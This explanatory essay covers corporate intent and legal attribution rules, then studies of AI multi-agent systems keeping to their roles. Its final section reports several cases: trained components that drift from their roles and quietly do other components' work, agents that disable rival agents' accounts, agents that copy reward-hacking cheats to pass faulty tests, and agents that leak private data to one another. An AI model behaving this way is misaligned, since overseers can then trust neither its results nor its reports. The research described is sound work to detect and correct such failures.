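The Uehiro Centre's *Are Corporations Moral Agents* (2015) considers a company that breaks the law partly because its commitment to beating competitors always outweighs its legal duties. It suggests that we might be justified in forcing such a company to consider the environment explicitly. Replacing the managers might not help if their successors inherited the same priorities, so something about the organization may need to change.

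Strudler's choice between the managers and the whole workforce may also be too narrow. Pettit describes a company as a legal entity with directors who govern it, shareholders who invest in it, and managers and workers it employs. Such an entity isn't identical to any of these groups, so a few people could act for it without being the company. But his description leaves open which people's purposes are the company's. The four department heads are good evidence of a lasting policy in engine development, but engine development was only one part of Volkswagen.

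### A hidden policy or a conspiracy

A company may tell only a dozen people about a planned takeover, and the takeover is still the company's plan. Similarly, a fraud that most employees didn't know about wasn't necessarily a conspiracy within the company. It matters more whether the participants hid the fraud from people who could have stopped it.

Suppose some managers earn their bonuses by rigging an emissions test with software, hide this from everyone above them, and expect to lose their jobs if anyone finds out. They are conspiring inside the company, even if the company profits. If instead the directors told them to get the cars through the test and not to report how, the company has a hidden policy, even though the directors can truthfully say they never heard about the software.

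The two can look alike from outside, but they should leave different evidence:

| What to look at | Hidden policy | Conspiracy within the company | Volkswagen |
|---|---|---|---|
| People kept in the dark | Outsiders and staff who don't need to know | Also superiors who would stop it | Regulators and customers, but not the department's heads. The board's knowledge is unclear |
| Objections | Superiors hear them and give a ruling | Participants avoid or silence the objector | Heads of department let the project proceed in 2006 and 2007 |
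| Changes of staff | Successors take the practice over with the post | The practice ends unless participants recruit the successor | It continued under later heads |
| Purpose | An aim that the company already pursues | The participants' private gain | American sales, which were a company goal |

No single row is decisive. For example, conspirators can serve a company's aims out of misplaced loyalty, and they can recruit a new head of department. But together, the evidence strongly suggests that engine development had a hidden policy of cheating. By 2015, supervisors were instructing people to conceal it. That August they approved a script for keeping the defeat device secret in a meeting with California's regulators, and the employee who revealed it had to disobey them.

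It is harder to say whether the policy was Volkswagen's, because the admitted facts only cover people up to the level just below the Management Board. The board matters here for more than its place on the chart, because the supervisors would probably have treated its order to stop as final, so its members could have ended the scheme or let it continue. If they knew and did nothing, or made it clear that they preferred not to know, there is a strong case that Volkswagen intended to cheat. If they didn't know, and would have stopped the scheme if they had, then a group inside Volkswagen intended the fraud, while the company intended to sell the cars.

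Board minutes are unlikely to settle this. Better evidence would be the messages board members received before the regulators found out, the questions they asked about how the engines passed, and how they treated people who brought bad news. Volkswagen's later conduct is weaker evidence, because by the time it dismissed six people, suspended eight and disciplined three more, it had to satisfy prosecutors. Its guilty plea isn't decisive either, because the company accepted responsibility for its employees' acts under American law, which doesn't require an answer to Strudler.

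A trial of six former Volkswagen managers and employees, which opened in Braunschweig in November 2026, may produce more evidence. dpa-AFX's *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess* (2026) describes it as the last trial there. It is the fifth criminal trial over the affair and began more than eleven years after the scandal broke, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess* (2026). Autohaus' *Neuer Anlauf für Betrugsprozess*, published earlier in November, noted that responsibility for the fraud was still unsettled.

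## How the law chooses between title, function and practice

The court in Braunschweig is trying individuals, so it can decide what they did without saying what Volkswagen intended. When the defendant is a company and the law covers only those who acted knowingly or intentionally, a court must decide what the company knew or intended, and it needs a rule of *attribution* to do so. Worthington (2015), in *Agents Behaving Badly*, quotes the judge Lord Walker, who defined attribution as the legal reasoning by which a human being's conduct or state of mind "is treated as" the company's, in order to settle the company's liability or rights.

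English law first looked to the top of the official structure. Judges and legislators have since moved some way from that approach, partly because large companies were so hard to convict.

### The directing mind

English courts traditionally asked whether the person at fault was the company's "directing mind and will". According to a lecture published by Lincoln's Inn (2018), Viscount Haldane made the phrase famous in his judgment in a case about a ship that ran aground after its badly maintained engines failed. The test doesn't require a formal decision. In 1956 the Court of Appeal found that a landlord company intended to occupy its own premises, although its directors had held no board meeting about it.

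The leading case arose in September 1969, when a Tesco supermarket in Northwich advertised giant packets of Radiant washing powder on a window poster at 2s. 11d., a shilling off the usual price. The evening before, an assistant had found none of the reduced packets left and had filled the shelf with ordinary ones without telling the store manager. Thomas Coane, a pensioner, had to pay the full 3s. 11d. and complained. Advertising a price lower than the real one was an offence, but a company had a defence if "another person" was to blame and the company itself had taken all reasonable precautions.

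In *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971), the House of Lords accepted this defence. The manager supervised about 60 people, but Tesco owned several hundred stores, and a branch inspector, an area controller and a regional director stood between him and the board. The judges held that he was "another person" because he did not do the work of a director or similar officer. Lord Diplock looked for the people entrusted with the company's powers by its constitution, or by its directors acting under it. His test is about as close as a legal test comes to Peter French's reliance on official materials.

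Practice in the store also differed slightly from Tesco's rules. Tesco required the manager to check the special offers and record the result in a book. On the morning of the complaint he had written "All special offers O.K." without looking at the soap powder, and he filled in the entries for earlier days that week only after an inspector had visited. The House of Lords held that Tesco had done its duty by setting up a good system and supervising it properly. That may have been fair to Tesco, since one careless manager doesn't show that the other stores ignored the system.

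Six weeks later, according to Hansard (1971), the MP Charles Fletcher-Cooke objected that nobody had expected the law to let a large company "escape simply by blaming one of its managers". The minister saw no significant loss of protection. But the test favours large companies, because the more levels a company has, the further its board is from anyone likely to break the law. In 2011 the Court of Appeal quashed the St Regis paper company's conviction for deliberately falsifying pollution records. The technical manager at one of its mills had falsified them, and he was too junior to be the company's directing mind.

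### A rule that depends on the law's purpose

Koo was the chief investment officer of Meridian, a Hong Kong firm. In 1990 Koo and a colleague used funds managed by Meridian to help a group buy 49% of a New Zealand company. The group planned to pay for the shares with the company's own cash. New Zealand law required anyone who knew they had a substantial holding in a listed company to give notice of it. Meridian gave no notice, and its board and managing director did not know that it held the shares.

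The Privy Council in London, then New Zealand's highest court of appeal, held in *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995) that Meridian had known about its shareholding. Lord Hoffmann explained that a court should start with the company's constitution, company law and the ordinary rules on agents. If these would defeat the purpose of a particular law, the court has to work out whose knowledge that law was meant to cover. The notice requirement would be of little use if it applied only once a board found out, so it covered the knowledge of whoever had bought the shares with the company's authority. Koo had that authority, so it didn't matter whether he was Meridian's directing mind.

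Koo had authority to trade but abused it, much as the manufacturer's engineer did when he took the bribe. On the acceptance view, the engineer's choice wasn't the company's. The Privy Council's decision doesn't contradict this. The Council had to decide whether Meridian knew that it held the shares, and it could find that Meridian did without finding that Meridian had bought them for reasons of its own.

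The purpose of the law can also be a reason not to attribute a person's conduct or state of mind to a company. In *Bilta v Nazir* (2015), the liquidators of a company sued its two directors and others over a tax fraud that had allegedly left it owing more than £38 million. One defendant argued that the company couldn't sue because the directors' dishonesty was also the company's. The UK Supreme Court rejected this argument, which would have treated the company as a willing party to a wrong against itself. Lord Neuberger thought attribution depends on the claim, so the same dishonesty might count against the company if an outsider sued it.

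The *Meridian* approach creates uncertainty. Oxford Law Blogs (2021) argues that it may do justice case by case but gives judges and litigants too little guidance, which could help explain why these disputes keep reaching the appeal courts. The approach can reach further down the organization chart than the Tesco test, but it still needs one person with the relevant knowledge, so it can't help when that knowledge is divided among several people.

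### People who do the job without the title

Courts had sometimes looked at practice even under the older rules. In a lease dispute reported in the Estates Gazette, one question was whether a landlord company had decided to run a service station itself. The only evidence came from its regional manager, Victor Moodie, who had held the post for ten years. He said he had made such decisions before and nobody had reversed one. The trial judge accepted that he had full authority. The evidence was reasonable but not conclusive, since he might have proposed only what his superiors wanted.

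Parliament relied on function more generally in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. If a senior manager commits a listed economic crime while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority, the company is guilty too. CMS's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* explains that lawmakers meant to loosen the directing-mind test, but only for offences such as fraud and false accounting. On 29 June 2026, section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act extended the rule to every criminal offence.

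A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in deciding how to run the whole or a substantial part of the company's activities, or in actually running them. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) says that this depends on real influence over decisions, not on job titles or formal reporting lines. A prosecutor would therefore need the kind of evidence Melville Dalton collected at the Milo plant, where the assistant manager ran the meetings. The crime need not be within anyone's authority, so a company can't defend itself, as John Danley feared it could, by saying that its rules never permitted the offence.

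A manager's real authority must also cover a substantial part of the company's business. Tesco's store manager ran one of several hundred stores, which is hardly a substantial part, so Tesco might escape liability today as well. The manufacturer's engineer would qualify only if buying valves were a large enough part of the company's business. Companies can also be liable under this test when most people would not regard them as having intended anything. According to Osborne Clarke, a company can be liable even when it is the victim of its senior manager's crime. Brightmine's *What is the impact of the Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds that reasonable procedures to prevent the crime are no defence.

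Company law has a different rule for shadow directors, who guide a board from outside. The Companies Act 2006 defines them as people whose directions or instructions the directors are "accustomed" to following. In *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Deverell* (2000), the Court of Appeal applied an earlier version of this definition to two advisers to a failed travel company. Neither was on the board, but the court held that both were shadow directors. Advice could be enough, without orders, if the board habitually followed it. The advisers needed real influence over the company's affairs, but not control of all of them.

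This definition rests on practice, but it covers only people who direct the board. The engineer isn't a shadow director, because he guides the head of purchasing, not the board. Nor are the OpenAI employees who got their chief executive back, because a board that gives in once isn't accustomed to obeying. The definition also isn't a test of what the company intends. A court can use it to impose a director's duties on the person who directs the board, or to ban that person from running companies.

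### Liability for any employee

Under American federal law, a company is guilty if an employee commits a crime within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. The employee's rank mostly doesn't matter. The Supreme Court approved this kind of liability in 1909, in a case about illegal rebates that railroad employees gave to sugar shippers.

*United States v. Hilton Hotels Corp.* (1972) shows how far the rule goes. Hotels in Portland, Oregon, had formed an association to attract conventions and wanted their suppliers to help pay for it. They agreed to favour suppliers who contributed and to buy less from those who didn't, which was an illegal boycott. Hilton's managers testified that they bought supplies only on price, quality and service, and that they had twice told the hotel's purchasing agent to stay out of the boycott. The agent admitted threatening a supplier anyway,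 and said he did it because he was angry with its representative. The appeals court upheld the company's conviction.

If the managers were telling the truth, the agent broke both the official policy and the rule in force, and it is very hard to say that Hilton intended the threat. But the court noted that delegation in complex businesses makes it difficult to identify the people responsible. It held that a company can't clear itself with general instructions that it doesn't take adequate steps to enforce, which gives companies a good reason to watch their purchasing agents.

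This rule does not distinguish a company's practice from one employee's bad temper. But under Department of Justice guidelines, American prosecutors are supposed to consider how pervasive the wrongdoing was when they decide whether to bring charges.

In 1987 another federal appeals court went further and approved a jury instruction that a bank knew everything its employees knew collectively. This solves the problem of five employees who each know a fifth of the story, but it ignores how the employees were organized, which according to French distinguishes a company from a mob.

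### Corporate culture

Australia's Criminal Code of 1995 lets a court look beyond individuals to a company's culture. If an offence requires intention, knowledge or recklessness, the prosecution has to show that the company authorized or permitted the offence, even if only tacitly. It can prove this from what the board or a senior manager did, or by showing that the company had a culture that "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to non-compliance" or failed to create one that required people to obey the law.

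The Code defines corporate culture as an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice that exists throughout the company or in the part where the relevant activities took place. A court may also consider whether the offender reasonably expected a senior manager to approve. This is close to looking for a rule in force, so the export firm that bribes customs officers couldn't defend itself by citing its code of conduct.

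Prosecutors have seldom relied on these provisions, so no culture case is as well known as Tesco's. The wording also covers very different things. A firm that directs its staff to bribe officials plainly intends bribery, while one that tolerates it may only want the sales, as Wells Fargo's retail arm did. A culture can *lead to* an offence that nobody wanted, and failing to build a better one looks more like negligence. All of these can satisfy the Code's requirement of intention. A court can also convict the whole company because of one department's culture, without deciding whether the intention was the company's or the department's.

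### Intentions in systems

The Australian legal scholar Elise Bant has proposed a more general theory, called *systems intentionality*. In *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, Bant (2025) argues that a company's state of mind exists in, and can be seen in, the systems of conduct, policies and practices that its people actually follow from day to day, which can differ sharply from the written ones. The board is one such system, but few companies of any size could operate through their boards alone.

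Bant illustrates the idea with a cook. Someone who follows a cake recipe shows an intention to bake a cake, whether a helper beats the eggs out of kindness or in the hope of ruining the cake. Likewise, an employee's private motives usually don't matter if the employee does what the system requires. If the cook claims to be making a cake but produces pancakes, Bant would presume that the cook is using a pancake recipe and expect the cook to prove otherwise, perhaps by showing that the food processor broke. If the cook keeps producing pancakes and changes nothing, the claim of a mistake becomes very hard to believe.

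The argument about repetition has a precedent in French's own work. In a 1984 article that Bant cites, French proposed a "principle of responsive adjustment", roughly that an agent that learns of the harm it has done and doesn't change its ways can become answerable for the original act.

Bant distinguishes the general intention to run a system from the specific intention to bring about its results. She thinks every system shows a general intention, because people don't coordinate their steps by accident. Whether it also shows a specific intention depends on its features, including its default settings, what it leaves out and how the company responds to complaints. The same reasoning covers automated systems, so Bant sees no point in searching for a guilty programmer if the software's settings already show what the company wanted from it.

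The theory reached Australia's highest court in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). Productivity Partners ran Captain Cook College, which sold online courses. The government paid each student's fees, and the student then owed the government that amount plus 20%. Outside agents recruited many of the students, and the College knew some agents might enrol people who were unsuitable or didn't realize they had signed up. The College used to phone new students to check for this, and it withdrew those who never went online and couldn't be reached. In September 2015 it dropped both controls. About $54 million in revenue was at stake, according to Johnson Winter Slattery's *High Court on unconscionable conduct*.

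The College argued that its conduct couldn't be unconscionable, as liability required, because it had never intended anyone to be cheated. All seven judges ruled against it. *Unconscionability and Accountability* (2024) reproduces much of the reasoning of two of them, Chief Justice Gageler and Justice Jagot, who thought the College's argument left out important facts. The College had changed the system to reverse a falling market share, knowing that more unsuitable students would probably enrol and stay enrolled. The two judges approved the trial judge's analysis, which included the remark that the situation would have been "quite different" if the College had meant to protect people and misjudged how to do it.

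Justice Gordon adopted Bant's approach and wrote that corporations "think" and act through systems. Justice Edelman reached a similar position separately. In *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine*, Cheong counts Justices Steward and Beech-Jones as supporters of Gordon's reasoning, which would give it a majority. Bant, more cautiously, calls this arguable.

Gordon and Edelman seem to differ on whether a system needs senior approval. Edelman referred to systems "built with the authority of senior persons controlling the company", while Gordon accepted that a system may "develop organically as a practice". Bant prefers Gordon's view, because otherwise senior people could escape responsibility by remaining ignorant of what their subordinates did. She also cites the legal scholar Rachel Leow, who argues that companies may allocate powers in practice quite differently from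 the formal hierarchy. The engineer's five years of choosing suppliers could count on Gordon's wording, but on Edelman's they might not count until someone senior had approved the arrangement.

The High Court of Australia didn't have to resolve this in the College's case, because Blake Wills, the chief operating officer of the College's parent company, knew the essential facts about the changes. The court held him liable too, and held the parent company liable by attributing his knowledge and conduct to it, which is an ordinary kind of attribution. Pursuit's *The game is up for corporate fraudsters* therefore goes further than the facts required when it says that courts can now assume a predatory business model was deliberate. A harder test would be a case in which no senior person knew about the harmful practice.

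In April 2026, a judge of the Supreme Court of Victoria approved systems intentionality as a way to prove a public body's state of mind in a claim for misuse of public office (*Totoev Pty Ltd v Melbourne Water Corporation*). Cheong argues that English courts have begun to reason the same way in cases about parent companies' responsibility for harm connected with their subsidiaries. But those are negligence cases, in which a court can examine how a group was run without deciding what it intended.

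Bant admits that her account of when a company has adopted a system as its own is underdeveloped. The Bank Wiring men's limit on output was an effective system, but Western Electric hadn't adopted it. She would look for signs of tacit approval, such as training people in a practice or promoting them for it. That distinguishes the clear cases, but it again requires deciding who can approve something for the company.

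### One false certificate

Suppose the manufacturer's engineer knowingly sends a safety regulator a false test certificate for some valves, because he wants to help the company meet a deadline. Whether the company knowingly misled the regulator depends on the rule:

| Rule | Did the company knowingly mislead the regulator? |
|---|---|
| Directing mind | No, unless the board had entrusted him with its own powers over such matters |
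| *Meridian* | Probably, if the safety law is aimed at whoever deals with certificates |
| Senior manager | Only if he helps run a substantial part of the business |
| American employee liability | Yes, if sending certificates is part of his job |
| Corporate culture | Yes, if the culture around him encouraged or tolerated such lies |
| Systems intentionality | Yes, if false certificates are part of how the company gets valves approved |

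These rules do not all try to detect the same intention, and several would be very bad at it. A legislature can have a good reason to punish a company whatever it intended. It may want companies to check their certificates, and the American rule gives them a strong incentive to do so. A regulator may want accurate information quickly, and a *Meridian* rule suits that purpose well. Neither purpose requires the lie to be the company's own decision.

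Lord Hoffmann went further in *Meridian*, writing that there is no such thing as "the company as such", only the applicable rules. That may be enough for a judge, but it doesn't answer French, whose recognition rules are ones that people inside a company use. A court can impose a rule of attribution that nobody at the company has heard of, and Parliament can change the rule overnight, as it did in June 2026. Neither would change how the manufacturer's staff choose valves.

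Rules about proof are closer to the facts, because a company's regular conduct is evidence of what it intends. But when Bant asks the company to prove that a harmful practice was a mistake, she is partly deciding who should lose if the evidence is inconclusive. It is reasonable to put the burden on companies, since they hold most of the records and can best explain why a safeguard disappeared. However, a company that lost a safeguard by accident and can no longer show how would then lose the case even though it never had the alleged intention.

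## Whether teams of AI models keep to their assigned roles

When a company can't show how a safeguard disappeared, it is often because nobody wrote down who dropped it. Developers of AI systems, by contrast, can record nearly every message their systems produce. Some of them now build *multi-agent systems*, in which several AI models, or copies of one, divide a task by assigned roles and pass work to one another. One might plan, another look things up and another check the result. The developer's description of these roles resembles an organization chart, and researchers have begun to measure how closely the models follow it.

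### Roles in code and roles in prompts

These systems mostly use large language models, which generate text a piece at a time. An *agent* consists of such a model and the ordinary computer code around it, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls a *harness*. The harness runs tools such as web searches, keeps track of the task, and assembles the text that the model receives. That text includes a *prompt*, which gives instructions in plain language, such as "You are a careful Reader."

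Code enforces some parts of a role, while others are only instructions in a prompt. If the harness gives a model no way to make payments, the model can't pay anyone, whatever its prompt contains. But a checker told in its prompt not to plan may still produce a plan, and the code will deliver it like any other message. Maliha, Pramanik and Jha (2026), in *ATC*, point out this weakness in fixed workflows, which control the order in which agents communicate but not what each agent writes.

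The code also determines which component's output counts as the system's. If the harness shows users whatever the last model produces, that is the system's answer, even if an earlier model did all the work. People in a company can stop following one of Peter French's recognition rules, but a rule in code stays in force until somebody changes the code. Still, the rule doesn't ensure that the last model makes the decision, just as requiring the head of purchasing to sign every order doesn't ensure that the head of purchasing decides what to buy.

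According to Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), some developers choose an arrangement of agents because it sounds sophisticated. Some companies probably choose their organization charts for the same reason. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that developers would rely less on elaborate prompts and more on training. However, training can itself cause a model to depart from its role.

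### Training that rewards only the final answer

Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026), in *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, trained two small systems of AI components and checked whether the components kept doing their assigned jobs. They found a failure they call *role drift*, in which the job a component comes to do differs from the one it was assigned. They trained the systems with reinforcement learning, in which a system produces many answers and the training makes the kinds of output that earned a reward more likely. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was right.

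One system answered yes-or-no questions from Wikipedia. One model turned each question into a search query, a fixed search program found a passage, and a second model, the Reader, gave the answer. Both models had 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small by current standards. The Reader's prompt included instructions to use the retrieved passages and not to rely on outside knowledge that conflicted with them.

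To test whether the Reader did this, the researchers altered the evidence. For example, Mount Tamalpais and Mount Diablo are both in California, but one altered passage put Mount Diablo in Nevada. A Reader doing its job should then answer no when asked whether the mountains are in the same state. Before reinforcement learning, the Reader followed altered evidence 86% of the time. By the end, it did so only 54% of the time (59% in the paper's table of final results), not far above the 51% it would score if it ignored the passages. Over the same period, the system got better at answering ordinary questions.

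The search program sometimes found the wrong passage, so answering from the model's memory was often safer. The reward did not distinguish between answers from memory and answers based on the passage. But a Reader that answers from memory is reliable only while its memory matches the documents. If a shop used one to answer customers from its price list, the Reader might keep quoting last year's prices after the shop had changed the list.

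The other system answered multi-step questions. A *Decomposer* with 7 billion parameters split each question into simpler ones, and a *Solver* with half a billion answered them in order and gave the final answer. The Decomposer could see the supporting passages, but its prompt told it not to put answers from them into its sub-questions. The researchers chose a weak Solver because developers often have a capable model plan and a cheap one carry out the plan, and because the mismatch increased the pressure on the Decomposer to take over the Solver's work.

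The share of sub-questions that contained an answer rose from 14% before training to 60% after it. The Reader had drifted gradually, but this share tripled in a single round of training, after the fourth of ten. It rose in all three runs of the experiment, by a factor of two to five.

In one example, the system had to name another county that borders the county containing Imperial, a place in Texas. The prompt asks for a placeholder, "#1", wherever a sub-question depends on the answer to the first one:

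| Sub-question | In line with the role | What the Decomposer produced, in substance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Where is Imperial? | Where is Imperial, Texas? |
| 2 | Which other county borders #1? | Which counties are near Pecos County, Texas? |
| 3 | Not needed | Which other county borders Pecos County, Texas? |

The Decomposer had found Pecos County in the passages and put it into two of its three sub-questions. The Solver could therefore get the first sub-question, about Imperial's location, wrong without affecting the rest. The Solver still has to find the bordering county, Crockett, so the Decomposer has done only part of the Solver's work. When the Decomposer also puts the final answer in a sub-question, the Solver just has to copy it, much as the head of purchasing signs for whatever supplier the engineer names.

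### Holding a component to its role

Cao and colleagues also propose a remedy, which starts by measuring what difference the role prompt makes. A language model gives a probability to every *token*, a word or part of a word, that could come next. The researchers compare these probabilities under the role prompt and under a neutral prompt that leaves out the special instructions. They call the difference the *role utility* of the token:

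u = log p(token given role prompt) − log p(token given neutral prompt)

As an invented example, suppose a Decomposer is about to write either "#1" or "Pecos". Their probabilities are 60% and 30% under the neutral prompt, and 80% and 10% under the role prompt. Using natural logarithms, u is log(0.8/0.6) = 0.29 for "#1" and log(0.1/0.3) = −1.10 for "Pecos". The role prompt quadruples the odds of the placeholder "#1" over "Pecos", from 2:1 to 8:1. If the probabilities after training are 30% and 60% under both prompts, both values of u are zero because the role prompt no longer makes a difference.

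The remedy, *Role Anchor*, subtracts a penalty from the reward when u changes during training. At each point, it takes the five most likely tokens, subtracts their average u from each token's u, and squares the change in the result since before reinforcement learning. In the example with two tokens, the values relative to the average changed from 0.69 and −0.69 to zero, so the penalty is 0.69², or about 0.48. The researchers multiply this by a number λ, which sets how much the role counts relative to accuracy.

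The penalty protects the influence of the role prompt, which isn't quite the same as protecting the role. Suppose training changes the odds under the neutral prompt to 8 to 1 in favour of "Pecos". A role prompt that still makes the odds for the placeholder four times as high leaves them at 2 to 1 in favour of "Pecos". The Decomposer now usually plants the answer, but the penalty is zero. To show that the remedy works, the researchers therefore needed separate tests of what the components did. These came out well:

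| System | Measure after training | Reward only | Reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Correct answers | 44.7% | 38.0% |
| Reader | Follows altered evidence | 58.9% | 86.9% |
| Decomposer and Solver | Correct answers | 55.0% | 29.7% |
| Decomposer and Solver | Sub-questions containing an answer | 59.6% | 14.3% |

The Reader lost some accuracy and kept its role. The Decomposer and Solver lost much more accuracy. Training on the reward alone had raised their accuracy by 31 points, but with the penalty the gain was only 5.7 points. The share of the gain lost averaged 86% across the three runs, give or take 19 points. (Calculated from the average gains, the loss is 82%.) Cao and colleagues conclude that most of the apparent learning was the Decomposer doing the Solver's job.

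That is probably right, but a penalty can also hinder legitimate learning, and their data doesn't completely separate the two. With the penalty, training no longer changed the Decomposer in the direction associated with planting answers. But it hardly changed the Decomposer in any consistent direction, which could mean that there was little else to learn or that the penalty made learning harder. The rise in planted answers is more certain than the 86%.

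Enforcing a role doesn't always reduce accuracy. When the researchers compared penalties of different strengths on the Reader, the weakest raised its accuracy from 34% to 41% and made it follow the evidence more often. But the starting figures differ from those in the main results, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The method also needs access to a model's parameters, so it can't be used on many commercial models.

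### Role failures in running systems

Models can also depart from their roles without further training. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures in 1,642 recorded runs of seven multi-agent frameworks into 14 kinds. Only 1.5% of the failures were cases of an agent disobeying its assigned role. In ChatDev, a framework that imitates a software company, the chief product officer agent sometimes ended discussions without the chief executive agent's agreement. Correcting this raised ChatDev's success rate by 9.4%, so a rare kind of failure can still be worth fixing.

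The 1.5% figure comes from a study of failures, so it is a poor guide to how common role drift is. A Decomposer that plants answers gets more questions right, so anyone who looks only at failed runs will miss most of what it does. Some breaches of a role may also fall under other categories, such as withholding information from another agent.

Maliha and colleagues instead had every turn judged for whether the output suited the agent's role. Their teams had ten or twelve agents, with roles such as planner, retriever, verifier and executor. They also tested a method of their own, which gives each role a contract that lists required and prohibited behaviour. A program checks each message against the contract before the other agents see it, and has the message rewritten if it goes too far. These are the results for their most varied team, on simulated office work:

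| Arrangement | Turns that suited the role | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| One agent does everything | 65.8% | 55.1% |
| Roles in prompts only | 67.4% | 59.2% |
| Fixed workflow | 78.2% | 66.8% |
| Contract checked at every message | 93.5% | 76.4% |

Messages would be expected to fit their roles better after a program has had them rewritten to fit, so the rise in completed tasks is better evidence that the contracts help. The single agent got nearly the same score as the agents with only prompts, even though it had no colleagues whose work it could take over. This makes it hard to say what the score measures, so we can't safely conclude from it that agents with only prompts leave their roles a third of the time.

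Restrictions can also get lost when one agent hands work to another. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls this *constraint drift*. In one example, an agent must not delete anything outside a particular folder, but a summary turns this into an instruction to "clean up irrelevant files". In another, permission to read a file becomes permission to edit it. Both examples are illustrations, and the paper didn't test delegation.

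They did measure leaks of private information, in 4,979 records of agents working on healthcare, financial, legal and corporate tasks. Filtering the final answers cut the share of runs that leaked private information in those answers from 27.2% to 2.9%, but agents still passed private information to each other in 68.8% of runs. Filtering their messages as well would have cut that share to 3.3%. This estimate comes from replaying old records, though, and working agents might have behaved differently without the information.

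Other work on delegation has so far mostly classified failures and proposed designs. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists "scope distortion" as a delegation failure, and *Maat* (2026) proposes checking role boundaries with ordinary code, but has only limited test results for that check. It seems very likely that restrictions get lost in delegation, but these studies don't show how often.

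An agent can also stick to its role too closely. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that keeps rejecting answers that are already good enough, forcing the searching agents to start again. The effect is like working to rule, but without any intent to cause a delay. Shen and colleagues added a supervising agent to a team with five roles. It made the team's results worse when guided only by a prompt, but improved them by 5.34 points after training.

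Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company's researchers gave three agents the same program to translate, each into a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The agents disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that kept shutting down their rivals' work. Each agent was following its instructions. With one of the newer models, Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out.

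### Cheating that spreads between agents

The sociologists at Hawthorne and the gypsum plant found workers following a different rule from the official one. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether AI agents do something similar, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents solved programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so that correct code would always fail it. They were told not to write code just to pass a test, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. "Cheating" here means producing code that broke this rule, whatever the reason.

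Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When lone agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 agents in teams that didn't receive it.

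Once a teammate's cheat appeared in the record as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Further experiments, all with the same OpenAI model, changed what accompanied the cheat:

| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| A cheat marked as accepted | 96% |
| The same, plus a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
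| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, plus an honest agent's warning | 82% |
| A cheat with no label, plus the same warning | 20% |

Vaid suggests that the agents treat the label as permission, and they did often cite the acceptance in their written reasoning. But they could also see working code in the record, for a problem that every honest attempt had failed to solve. This would help explain why many of them copied a cheat that the reviewer had rejected. Both explanations are probably partly right.

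The written rule stayed the same, but the agents' behavior followed what the automatic check allowed. If an organization's rules are the ones its members accept, the cheating resembled a rule in two ways, because agents did it regularly and cited the practice as a reason. But there was little sign that they would criticize an agent for *not* cheating, so it is better to call it a tolerated practice than a rule.

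Cheating also depended heavily on what the agents could see. Given a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the gap narrowed, with rates of 39% and 32%. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, where 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with only 2% of the others. But when these networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

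The results don't show how often cheating would start in ordinary use, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The model may behave differently in other settings, since Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats much more often than an OpenAI model did.

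### A manager for a vending business

In 2025 Anthropic let an AI agent called Claudius run a small shop in its offices, with help from the company Andon Labs. Claudius lost money, partly because staff could talk it into discounts. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which Anthropic added a manager called Seymour Cash. Cash set sales targets and announced that all financial decisions needed its approval and that nothing should sell at a margin below 50%.

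Discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items as before. But Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, each of which lost the shop all the revenue from a sale. Cash approved roughly 89% of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently and turned down more than a hundred. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning.

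In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior has good reason to approve most proposals from a subordinate who knows more than she does. Cash had no such reason, because it ran on the same AI model as Claudius and shared its weaknesses, including an eagerness to please. Cash's second opinion therefore added little. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite Cash's management.

Even the position of the manager, Cash, was insecure. While staff were voting on a name for the new agent, Claudius mistook the vote for an election of a chief executive and announced that an employee named Mihir had won. The people running the experiment had to step in and give the job back to Cash. Claudius could announce a new chief executive without following any procedure, whereas OpenAI's staff needed their board to restore Sam Altman.

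Requiring Claudius to follow a procedure helped more than the manager did. Claudius had to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them. A separate agent that handled custom merchandise also did well, which Anthropic attributes partly to the clear division of work. But the company introduced better models and tools during the same period, so none of these effects is certain.

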